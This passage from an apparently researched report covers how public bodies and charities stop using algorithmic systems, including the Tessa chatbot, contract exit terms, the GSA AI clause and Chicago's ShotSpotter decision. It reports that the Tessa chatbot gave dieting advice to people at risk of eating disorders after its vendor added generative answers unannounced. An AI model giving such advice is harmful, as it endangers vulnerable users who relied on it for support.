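A vendor can change a system that carries another organisation's name, as happened with the chatbot Tessa. Researchers designed Tessa with funding from NEDA, the eating disorders charity, and scripted its replies. It offered an introduction and eight conversations to women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, according to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. Cass, a mental health chatbot company, operated Tessa for NEDA as a free service.

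Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that designed the chatbot Tessa, said, "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails" (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). This may have been too confident even about the original version. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that Tessa also contained a "proprietary AI algorithm" and sometimes replied badly. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa told them to "keep on recognising your great qualities".

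Later in 2022, after Tessa was already on NEDA's website, Cass added generative AI to all its products, according to Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, called the change a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now generate answers that nobody at NEDA or on the design team had written.

Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said to NPR that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can allow a vendor to update its product without asking the customer each time.

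It is harder to establish who knew that Tessa was giving bad advice. In October 2022 NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, in which the bot told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it had come from the scripts, not from generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. So NEDA knew months before the scandal that Tessa could give unsuitable answers, but it is still disputed whether NEDA knew that the bot had started writing its own.

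NEDA and Cass also blamed outsiders. Thompson told VentureBeat, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that traffic had risen by 600 percent and that "bad actors" had tried to trick the bot. This is a poor explanation for the screenshots that led to Tessa's shutdown, because Sharon Maxwell, the activist who posted them, had asked the bot how it supported people with eating disorders and then followed up on its answer about "healthy eating habits".

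NEDA switched Tessa off less than 24 hours after Maxwell gave it the screenshots, apparently by removing the bot from its own site. Thompson said NEDA would not put Tessa "back on our website" until it was confident this could not happen again, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. Because NEDA controlled the place where people found the bot, it could end the harm without Cass's help. But Cass controlled what the bot said, so NEDA would presumably have needed Cass to bring back a version that used only the scripts.

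### What else fails when a system stops

NEDA could act within a day partly because no other system relied on Tessa's answers. When other work uses a system's output, the owner has to find and change every step that depends on it before safely turning the system off. Johnson and colleagues call this a "domino effect".

When a vendor retires a model, the first things to fail are usually other programs that depend on it. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service that links apps into automatic workflows, that any workflow using two retiring Claude models would fail after that date. Vendors can also withdraw supporting tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its store of reusable prompts, so customers that kept prompts there had to move them into their own code, even if the model they used was still available.

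Replacing a model often requires changes to the systems and procedures built around it. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, removing Claude from Pentagon systems would probably take at least three months, partly because operators would have to reconfigure data inputs and check that the replacements worked as expected. In a benefits agency, letters to claimants may quote the model's score, appeals may depend on it, and managers may have set staffing levels assuming that software would sort the claims.

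Switching off a stand-alone product can still leave people without help. NEDA was also closing its human helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Thompson later said NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. NEDA still had a screening tool and a map of resources, but people who wanted a conversation could no longer talk to either the helpline staff or the bot.

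### What a workable fallback contains

Johnson and colleagues advise owners to reduce dependencies and to budget for back-up plans before they need them. A plan that says only "return to manual processing" is unlikely to work, as Arkansas found. For the invented city's risk score, a workable fallback procedure would need to settle several practical matters in advance:

- The software releases a claim if no score arrives within an hour, and sends a small random sample to investigators so that the city still checks for fraud.
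- Investigators review some claims without seeing the score every month, so that they keep the skill and the city knows how many claims they can handle.
- Whoever funds the rent support has already agreed in writing that the city may decide claims this way.
- Someone on duty has both the authority to order a stop and the access to carry it out, along with a number at the integrator that somebody answers at weekends.
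- The city keeps its own record of every score and every claim it held. Most owners in Johnson and colleagues' cases never went back over the decisions that an abandoned system had made, and without such records the city couldn't do so even if it wanted to.

The city should also test the plan by turning the score off for a day, which is the easiest way to find dependencies that nobody wrote down.

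The fallback can include a second supplier, but it has to offer a different developer's model. Anthropic says customers can run Claude on more than one platform and switch between them. This helps if one platform goes down, but not if Anthropic retires the version on all of them or if the city objects to the model itself. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both the current model and its replacement before switching, and comparing their answers, speed and cost. For a risk score, the city would also have to compare which families each model flags.

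## How contracts and procurement rules make stopping easier or harder

An agency with a tested fallback procedure can work without a system but may still owe money for it after switching it off. Contracts rarely force a customer to use what it has bought, but they determine what it pays if it stops early, what it can take with it and how much it can learn about the system while deciding whether to stop. A contract can create *lock-in*, the costs and dependencies that make it hard to leave a vendor, even when switching is technically simple.

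### Terms that affect the cost of leaving

How easily a buyer can stop using an algorithm depends much on what happens when the contract reaches its end date. With a *renewal option*, the buyer can extend the contract, often by a year at an agreed price; otherwise the contract ends. With *automatic renewal*, the contract continues unless the buyer gives notice by a deadline that may fall months before the end date. An agency that has lost track of a system will therefore drop it if the contract has a renewal option, but will pay for another year if renewal is automatic.

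*Termination for convenience* lets the customer end a contract early without showing that the vendor failed. US federal contracts normally include this right. The government pays for the work already done and for reasonable costs that the termination causes, but not for the profit the vendor expected to make on the rest. A city that buys on a software company's standard terms may not have this right. The federal rules may change. CGP's *Friday Flash* (2026), a newsletter for government contractors, lists a proposal to amend the part that covers termination.

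*Termination for default* requires the customer to show that the vendor broke the contract. Cambridge could do this easily after Flock's technicians put cameras back up. It is harder to show that a harmful risk score breaches a contract. If the contract promises only that a score will arrive within two seconds, a vendor can fulfill it with unfair scores. Alleging default is also risky for the customer. Under standard federal terms, a mistaken termination for default counts as one for convenience, so the government pays on that basis. A buyer without a convenience clause could owe the vendor damages.

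A *minimum spending commitment* requires the customer to buy a certain amount over the contract's life, usually in return for a discount. If the commitment still applies after termination, a customer that leaves early may save very little money.

*Exit assistance* is the vendor's duty to help the customer move to a new system. It can include exporting records, explaining how the old system works, and running it alongside the new one for a few weeks. If the contract doesn't set a price for this help, the customer has to negotiate one at a point when only the vendor can do the work.

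The contract should also settle who owns the data and the configuration. In the invented city, the claimants' records clearly belong to the city. But the old scores, the threshold of 70 and the rules that assign claims to investigators may exist only in the integrator's software, in a format that no other program can read. The city needs the scores to reopen past decisions, and it needs the threshold and the rules to set up a replacement.

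Under *source-code escrow*, a vendor deposits its code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if, for instance, the vendor goes bankrupt. This mainly protects a customer that wants to keep a system running. It would give little help to the invented city, which has one engineer and would also need the model's weights and machines to run them on. The scoring model belongs to the vendor, so the integrator couldn't deposit it.

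Confidentiality clauses can stop a customer from testing a product or sharing the results. This makes every other exit right less useful, because the city can't prove a default without evidence, and the director may have trouble persuading the council to pay for an early exit from a system that nobody has tested. Johnson and colleagues found that independent tests often led to a decision to abandon a system, so a ban on testing probably keeps some systems in use.

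Buying through an integrator complicates all of these terms. The city has no contract with the vendor, so it can demand only what the integrator has promised, and the integrator can safely promise only what it has obtained from the vendor. A right to test the model, for example, has to appear in both contracts for the city to rely on it. The integrator may also have made its own minimum spending commitment, which it will want the city to cover.

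### What leaving would cost the invented city

Suppose the city discovers that its risk score is unreliable, with 18 months left on a three-year contract. All the figures here are invented for illustration:

- The score is a separate item in the contract and costs $20,000 a month.
- The city could replace it with random checks by its own investigators. These would take six months to organise and then cost $10,000 a month.
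- If the city stops before then, temporary staff would have to check claims at $40,000 a month.
- The integrator would charge $60,000 to remove the score from the software and hand over the records.
- The score wrongly holds 100 claims a month, and each of those households gets its rent support late.

The table compares the total cost over the 18 months under two versions of the contract. In one, the city owes all the remaining fees whatever it does. In the other, it can terminate for convenience on a month's notice and pay nothing more.

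| When the city stops using the score | Claims wrongly held in the meantime | Cost if all fees remain due | Cost with termination for convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | $780,000 | $440,000 |
| In six months, when the replacement is ready | 600 | $540,000 | $300,000 |
| At renewal, in 18 months | 1,800 | $420,000 | $420,000 |

If all fees remain due, waiting for renewal is cheapest and stopping now costs almost twice as much. The city owes the remaining $360,000 whichever option it chooses, so that sum shouldn't influence the choice. But each further month of the score is then free to the city, while any other way of checking claims costs extra, so an official who looks only at the budget has a reason to leave a bad system running.

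If the contract allows termination for convenience, the city saves $20,000 for each month it doesn't use the score. The city then has no reason to wait for renewal, because leaving when the replacement is ready costs $120,000 less and spares 1,200 households a delay. Stopping now would cost $140,000 more than waiting for the replacement and spare another 600 households, or about $233 per household. Whether that is worth paying depends on what a late payment does to a household, and for a family facing eviction it is well worth paying.

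The other clauses matter less in this example. Free exit assistance takes $60,000 off every option, so their order doesn't change. Missing the deadline to prevent an automatic one-year renewal would cost $240,000. A minimum spending commitment can cancel most of the benefit of termination for convenience. If the city had to pay at least $300,000 of the remaining fees regardless, stopping now would cost $720,000 and stopping in six months would cost $480,000. Waiting for renewal would again be cheapest.

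A right to terminate for convenience therefore makes the biggest difference, unless a minimum commitment cancels its effect. But stopping immediately is the cheapest choice only if the city also has the replacement random checks ready. With both in place, stopping now would cost $260,000, less than any option in the table. If the checks were ready but all fees were still due, it would cost $600,000.

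These results depend on the score being a separate item. If the integrator sells it as an inseparable part of the case-management software, the city can terminate only by giving up the program that handles every claim. It could still ignore the scores or have the engineer block them, but it would keep paying for them.

### The savings from cancelled Homeland Security contracts

Cancellations also show how much the cost of replacement matters. Between January and September 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security cancelled all or part of nearly 440 contracts, working with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Homeland Security estimated that this avoided about $10.5 billion in costs, around 95 percent of it from technology contracts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in September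 2026 that the real figure would be lower, according to *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Most of the technology contracts were due to run for ten years, until fiscal 2034. The department still needed the services they covered, and spent $1.7 billion on them through other contracts in 2025. Spread evenly over the decade, the claimed savings would be roughly $1 billion a year, less than the department spent on replacements in the first year. The comparison is rough because some of the $1.7 billion may pay for work in later years. The auditors warned that any further spending on the same needs would reduce the savings again.

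The department also paid settlement costs and kept paying for work under contracts it had only partly terminated. In one case, the office of its chief information officer had committed nearly $167 million to a contract before partly terminating it, then spent more than $48 million on the work that continued.

These contracts covered technology in general, and the department cancelled them to save money, not because a system was harming people. The findings are therefore little help in judging whether ending a harmful AI system is worth the cost. They suggest, however, that officials overestimate the savings from cancelling a contract when they count the fees they will no longer pay and forget that someone still has to do the work.

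### What public buyers have to put in their contracts

In its 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), the White House Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to put protections against vendor lock-in into AI contracts. The memo's suggestions include knowledge transfer from the vendor, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract, and transparent pricing. In a footnote, it lists minimum spending among the practices that tie customers to one vendor, and suggests that agencies favour bidders who avoid them.

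The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It also covers older contracts if an agency extends them after that date, so agencies can fix old terms when they renew. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or ordinary commercial products in which AI plays a small part, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

The rules on testing are the most specific. The vendor must give an agency the access and time it needs to evaluate a system regularly. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has chosen itself, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. The contract also can't stop officials from sharing the results, or the vendor's testing methods, within their agency. This would help a manager who needs evidence to end a contract, but it gives the public no right to see that evidence.

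OMB asks for less when it comes to ending a system. Agencies should, where practicable, set "sunset criteria" in advance, such as a rise in cost or a drop in performance that would make them reconsider the system. OMB also encourages them to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on data formats, transfers and when access will expire. But by then the agency has announced that it is leaving, which weakens its bargaining position. The memo also sets no limit on what leaving may cost, so a contract with a vague promise of portability could satisfy it.

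The EU's model contract clauses for AI are voluntary. Public buyers can attach them to a contract as a schedule, using a full version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover areas such as risk management, human oversight, audits, and rights to a system's datasets. They leave payment and liability to the main contract. A European city that adopts the clauses word for word must therefore still negotiate what it will owe if it leaves early, the term that mattered most in the invented city's case.

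### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services, so its terms can reach much of the government. In March 2026, it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA proposed a revised version in June.

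The GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that applies before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause would take effect on 19 October and that officials could also add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product with one as an important feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The invented city's risk score would probably fall outside the clause even if a federal agency had bought it, because a scoring model need not be a language model.

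Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy parts of the issued clause, and describes its terms on model changes, testing and deletion. Several of the terms that affect stopping changed between March and September:

| Term | March draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending use | The government may suspend until the vendor resolves performance issues | The government may suspend at any time |
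| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs if it broke the "unbiased AI principles" | The contractor pays at most 25 percent of the affected order |
| Changes that make a model less safe or accurate | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Notice within seven days of identifying the change |
| Testing a successor before the old model goes | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones, if reasonable efforts allow | The same, with a weaker duty if another company controls the retirement |
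| Government tests of the live system | The contractor must provide the tools | The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |

#### Suspension and decommissioning

The change to suspension is the most useful one for an agency that wants to stop. Under the March and June drafts, the right to suspend lasted until the vendor had dealt with "performance issues", so a vendor could argue that there were none or that it had fixed them. The issued wording leaves the decision to the government. An agency that suspends use may still have to pay, however. If it pays by the request, it owes nothing once it stops sending them, but if it pays a flat fee, it still needs a termination clause to stop paying.

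The rule on decommissioning costs helps only an agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke it, so the invented city would get nothing if the score did harm but met the contract's terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft added a cap on these costs, and that an agency would first have to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. The city's three-year order for the score is worth $720,000, so a 25 percent cap would come to $180,000. That would cover the integrator's $60,000 removal charge and half of the $240,000 for temporary staff, if temporary staff count as a decommissioning cost.

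#### Notice of changes

The seven-day notice period for a harmful change starts when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after it has reached users. Zava points out that the notice therefore gives no advance warning. Still, a term like this one would have given NEDA a much stronger case against Cass. Cass could hardly have called a new answer-writing feature an ordinary upgrade if its contract had required it to describe any loss of safeguards.

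When another company decides to retire the model, the clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on that company's notice and requires best efforts to arrange access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. Anthropic, for example, announced on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's final day would be 30 November. A contractor using the full five business days would have told its customer on 7 October. A 30-day test starting that day would have ended on 6 November, leaving a little over three weeks for approval, retraining and the switch.

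That is feasible only for an agency that has already prepared its tests. OpenAI was also due to shut down Evals, its tool for testing models, on 30 November, so a team that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests during the same weeks.

#### Permitted uses and refusals

The March draft would have limited what vendors could forbid. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, wording close to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models. It also barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but did not require vendors to retrain a model to comply. This left a gap, because a model may refuse as a result of its training, with no separate filter that the vendor could switch off.

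*GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, a commentary by lawyers on JD Supra, asks who would decide what counted as a lawful purpose if the contractor disagreed. It also questions GSA's authority to impose such terms under a programme for buying commercial products, because federal rules require a waiver for terms that depart from customary commercial practice. The June draft narrowed the licence, which the contractors' trade group PSC (2026) welcomed.

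The issued clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. A vendor therefore can't use its policies or terms to take back a right that the clause gives the government, or to restrict the government's right to suspend use or test the live system.

#### What an agency can take with it

The March draft's portability terms required open formats and tools that let agencies export their data, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases. The exported files had to keep enough structure for another system to rebuild the data. Contractors could not use proprietary formats that required extra licences or made the government dependent on a vendor. These requirements are useful because a folder of documents with no record of how they relate to each other can take months to sort out.

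The draft also gave the government ownership of any model a vendor customised for it, while the vendor kept the underlying base model. An agency that leaves the vendor may therefore own a customised version it cannot run.

When a contract ends, the issued clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes, backups and copies, and to document the deletion, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. People whose claims the agency has refused may appeal after the contract ends, so if the agency wants to keep anything, it needs to give that direction before the deletion. Zava suggests asking for the format of the deletion record before signing, to check that it covers more than uploaded files.

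#### Objections and GSA's replies

Vendors' most persuasive objection was that the clause held integrators responsible for models they don't control. Will (2026) collected responses to the June draft in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which builds data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of such a model's behaviour, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, objected that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to model developers. Nvidia raised the opposite problem, that the rule could bind publishers of open models who never see government data.

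The companies had an interest in lighter obligations, but they were right about the supply chain. An integrator that promises 30 days with a successor model can't keep that promise if the developer gives only two weeks' notice. But if the integrator is excused, nobody the agency has a contract with is responsible.

When GSA published the March draft, it said it would consider comments but not formally respond to them, so its answers are mostly in the revisions. In the issued version, the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and contractors must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors. Fully open models, whose developers publish code and training data as well as weights, are exempt from the requirements on foreign control, but models with only open weights are not. A spokesperson told Will that GSA had incorporated feedback to reduce duplicated work and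 improve "commercial workability".

Civil-society groups worried more about political pressure on vendors. The earlier drafts required compliance with "unbiased AI principles", which in the March draft banned favouring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. That draft would have let an agency terminate a contract for a breach of the principles and charge the contractor for decommissioning. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups named the principles as a main concern in a joint letter.

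GSA removed most of that language. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the new version a significant improvement but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Since the government can also suspend use at any time, an agency could use such a vague test to drop a model for its politics and record the reason as a failed evaluation.

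A city could copy the clause into its own contracts, though it would have far less bargaining power than the federal government. It would also need to add a right to terminate for convenience. The March draft lacks one, probably because standard federal terms already provide it. A city that copied only the AI clause might be free to suspend its risk score at any time but still owe the monthly fee for the rest of the contract.

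## How public bodies decide to stop, and how vendors respond

When a contract allows a city to drop a system, several offices share the decision. A mayor or agency head usually decides whether to renew, the council controls the money and can pass laws, and a procurement officer runs the bidding for any replacement. The staff who use the system decide each day how much weight to give its output, so they can reduce a bad tool's effect but can't end its use. When these offices disagree, the advantage often lies with whoever prefers what will happen if nobody signs anything.

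### Chicago's decision to drop ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that detects gunfire, locates it and alerts the police, whether or not anyone has called 911. The company that runs it was also called ShotSpotter until 2023, when it became SoundThinking. Chicago signed its main contract in 2018, covering 117.5 square miles, mostly on the South and West Sides.

Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. He called the system unreliable and blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom a police officer shot in March 2021 while responding to an alert. On 13 February 2024 Johnson announced that the city would stop using ShotSpotter on 22 September. This date would keep the microphones on through the summer, when violence usually peaks, and through the Democratic National Convention in August.

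Johnson announced the city's exit three days before the existing contract expired, and SoundThinking had not yet agreed to the extension he needed. He therefore had three days to bargain with the only company that could keep the microphones running. The company had asked for 12 more months and the city had proposed nine, according to WTTW News' *Johnson Inks Extension With ShotSpotter Until September, Hours Before Contract Expires* (2024). They settled on the last day, agreeing to service until 22 September and then a two-month wind-down. Chicago paid $8.6 million for those nine months, compared with about $5.7 million for the previous nine, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M* (2024).

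Mayor Johnson needed no one else's permission for any of this. City officials said he could extend the contract without a council vote or competing bids. Dick Simpson, a former alderman and political scientist, told South Side Weekly that Chicago had generally left contracts to the executive, though very large ones sometimes needed the council's approval. Larry Snelling, the police superintendent Johnson had appointed the year before, publicly supported ShotSpotter but said he would not "dabble in politics".

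### The council votes to keep it

In May 2024 the council voted 34 to 14 for an order that required a council vote before ShotSpotter left any ward. WBEZ (2024) reported that SoundThinking had helped draft it. Johnson said the order "did nothing", and he ignored it without consequences.

Four days before the shutdown, the council voted 33 to 14 to pass an ordinance that would let Snelling sign a contract with SoundThinking without Johnson's approval. Fourteen of the 18 Black aldermen from the city's mostly Black wards voted for it, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. Johnson called the ordinance illegal and said he would veto it. Its supporters were one vote short of being able to override him.

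Even with that extra vote, the plan might have failed. Johnson could fire Snelling, who was therefore unlikely to sign. WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision* sets out the limits on each office:

| Office | What it could do about ShotSpotter | What stood in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Let the contract end, or extend it | Needed the vendor's agreement to extend |
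| City council | Reserve money and tell staff to seek bids | Could not sign a contract; had no lawyer of its own to enforce the ordinance |
| Police superintendent | Argue for the system | Could not normally sign contracts outside the procurement rules; served at the mayor's pleasure |
| Procurement officer | Run the bidding for a replacement | Had to choose the lowest bidder able to meet the city's standards |

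Most of Chicago's council and the head of its police wanted to keep ShotSpotter, but Mayor Johnson ended it by declining to sign. SoundThinking stopped sending live alerts on the night of 22 September and began taking down its equipment. The police kept access to old data for another 60 days, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council deals major blow to Mayor Johnson on ShotSpotter*.

### The evidence for and against

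The police and SoundThinking argue that most gunfire goes unreported, so a system that relies on 911 calls will leave some wounded people without help. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites research from Washington, DC, and Oakland in which only 12 percent of gunfire incidents led to a 911 call. In Englewood, one of Chicago's most violent districts, police received 17,775 alerts without a matching call between January 2018 and March 2024, and 5,719 with one. According to police figures that WBEZ published, officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to respond to an alert alone and 10 minutes 48 seconds to respond to a call alone. Chicago officers are trained to use tourniquets, so the faster response could matter a great deal to someone bleeding heavily.

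*Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, a November 2026 working paper, estimates ShotSpotter's effect on deaths among shooting victims. It examines more than 41,000 victims and compares those shot on either side of the borders between districts with and without ShotSpotter. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference equivalent to about 49 lives a year. That difference could be due to chance, and the paper calculates that it would take about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the question by the usual statistical standard.

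The researchers argue that a city can't wait that long and should weigh the odds. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so ShotSpotter would pay for itself by saving a single life a year. Hecke (2026) reports in *Study* that the researchers put the chance that its benefits exceeded its costs at between 70 and 99.6 percent. They reached the higher figure by assuming that ShotSpotter did not itself lead to more shootings.

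This is a good argument against treating an uncertain result as proof of failure. But the $9 million fee leaves out the time officers spent on alerts that turned up nothing and the effect on residents they stopped while responding. The city's inspector general reported in 2021 that fewer than one in ten alerts led to documented evidence of a gun crime, and that some officers cited the number of alerts in an area as an extra reason to stop or pat down people there. Chicago has since agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit over such stops and $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors had charged with murder on the basis of an alert, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*.

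Johnson's better evidence concerned crime. Researchers at Northeastern University, funded by the US Justice Department, found that ShotSpotter brought police to shootings faster and led them to seize more guns, but did not reduce shootings or help solve more of them. The study's author briefed Chicago officials a couple of weeks before the cancellation, and later wrote in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that cancelling "makes sense" on the evidence. Whether shootings fell is a fair test, since supporters originally sold the system to Chicago as a way to cut violence. The findings don't answer the later argument about getting help to people who have already been shot, which is stronger than Johnson has allowed.

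Homicide figures since the shutdown support each side less than it would like. In 2025, homicides fell by about 29 percent across the city, to a 60-year low, and by about 32 percent in the neighbourhoods that had lost their sensors. This makes it hard to claim that removing the sensors caused a surge in homicides. But homicides were falling in many US cities that year, and a general decline can hide a smaller number of deaths that faster help would have prevented.

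The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police reached other serious emergencies 4.2 minutes faster in the affected areas after the alerts stopped. SoundThinking's rebuttal is mostly convincing, because the analysis left out gunshot calls and compared a spring and summer with the following autumn and winter. Response times also improved by about two minutes in places that never had the sensors.

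Tim Hecke's news site CWB Chicago, whose coverage favours the gunshot-detection system, has collected 98 cases since the shutdown in which shooting victims seemed to wait a long time for help. In these cases, 61 percent of the victims died, compared with about 21 percent of all people shot in Chicago in 2026 (Hecke 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). But people too badly hurt to call for help are more likely both to wait and to die, so we can't tell from this difference how many of them an alert would have saved.

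### Two years without a replacement

Johnson's administration agreed to look for a new system and asked for bids in February 2025. Nine companies responded, including SoundThinking. The city wanted a system that would cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. It is unclear whether anyone sells such a system. By November 2025 the public safety office had reviewed the proposals and sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts. A year later she had not awarded a contract.

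Chicago aldermen had little success in finding out why the search for a ShotSpotter replacement had stalled. Roberts told a hearing in May 2026 that her staff were "working diligently" and that the talks had to stay confidential. In October she wrote that her testimony had led to inquiries that threatened a fair process, and she declined to give more testimony, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Confidential bidding protects competition, but it makes a slow process hard to tell from a deliberate refusal. Brian Hopkins, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wanted the mayor to admit it if the truth was "I've changed my mind. I don't want it", as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*.

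Pressure on Johnson, who is running for re-election, grew in the autumn. His administration announced a pilot of gunshot detection in six districts, but the interim police superintendent told aldermen he wished he knew more about it. On 3 November, 72 percent of voters in a non-binding referendum supported restarting gunshot detection. On 18 November the council voted 43 to 7 to give Roberts until 18 December to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

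In early December the pilot had still not started. More than half the council wanted Johnson to bring back the old ShotSpotter equipment temporarily, according to Focal News' *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026), which also reported the size of the two votes. Forty-three votes are far more than the 34 needed to override a veto. But the administration could satisfy the measure with an explanation instead of a contract, so the council still can't make it buy anything.

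### Oregon's child-welfare tool

Oregon's human services department took a few weeks to end its use of a child-abuse screening algorithm, with no public fight. The tool scored the risk to a child, and hotline workers had used it since 2018 to help decide which families to investigate. The department's own analysts had built it, inspired by a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

At the end of April 2022, the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny tool. It cited Carnegie Mellon University research which found that the tool, used alone, would have flagged a disproportionate share of Black children for mandatory investigation. Allegheny's hotline workers had disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, which reduced the disparity. About two weeks later, Oregon managers told staff by email that they would stop using the state's tool at the end of June. They described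 the change as a way to reduce racial disparities in investigations. A spokesman declined to give the Associated Press a fuller explanation.

The decision was simpler than Chicago's because one department built, ran and used the tool. There was no vendor to negotiate with or to campaign for the tool, and no expiring contract to extend at a higher price. The department also had a replacement, since it was moving hotline staff to Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that other states already used. Legislators' constituents were unlikely to notice that the score was gone, whereas many Chicago residents believed that ShotSpotter might save their lives.

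The newspaper coverage probably affected the timing, but it can't explain the decision by itself, since Allegheny County, the main subject of the story, kept its tool. Oregon may also have already been planning the move to standard questions. The department made the decision internally, so it didn't have to disclose any such plan at a public hearing. The lack of a fight made the decision quick, but it also left families with little information about how the old scores had affected them.

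### How SoundThinking fought for the contract

Johnson's election threatened SoundThinking's business well beyond Chicago. Its shares fell by more than a quarter within days, and its chief executive, Ralph Clark, wrote to staff about a "multi-prong approach" to strengthen support among police, aldermen and residents. Executives then sought meetings with the mayor's advisers and sent his chief of staff a fact sheet on the system's alerts, according to emails obtained by South Side Weekly. These efforts don't show whether the company believed in its product.

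Oakland's ethics commission fined the company $5,000 in 2019 for unlawful lobbying in 2014. The lobbying began after the police chief suggested that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Portland, Oregon, investigated the company in 2023 for possible lobbying violations while it was bidding for a contract there, according to OPB's *Gunshot detection company investigated for possible violations of Portland lobbying laws* (2023).

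The company also paid a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, to review a critical analysis of ShotSpotter in Chicago that the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights group, had published in 2021. Edgeworth's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* called the group's work misleading and its data source inappropriate. In an audit the company also commissioned, Edgeworth confirmed a 97 percent accuracy rate. That rate depends on police departments reporting the system's mistakes. If officers find nothing at the scene and report no error, the alert still counts as accurate, so the rate can be 97 percent even though the inspector general found that fewer than one alert in ten led to evidence of a gun crime.

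Commissioned research can still be right, as SoundThinking's critique of the Justice Project's map shows, but it is a poor guide to what the company would publish if the results were bad. SoundThinking's list of favourable response-time studies, now on its public website, is labelled "For internal and PR agency use".

The day before the September 2024 vote, SoundThinking offered to keep the system on until the end of 2025 for $9.5 million. Officials described this as a saving of nearly 50 percent, but the new price, about $620,000 a month, was almost the same as what Chicago had been paying before the expensive extension. Still, the offer gave aldermen a new reason to vote for the system when they had only days left.

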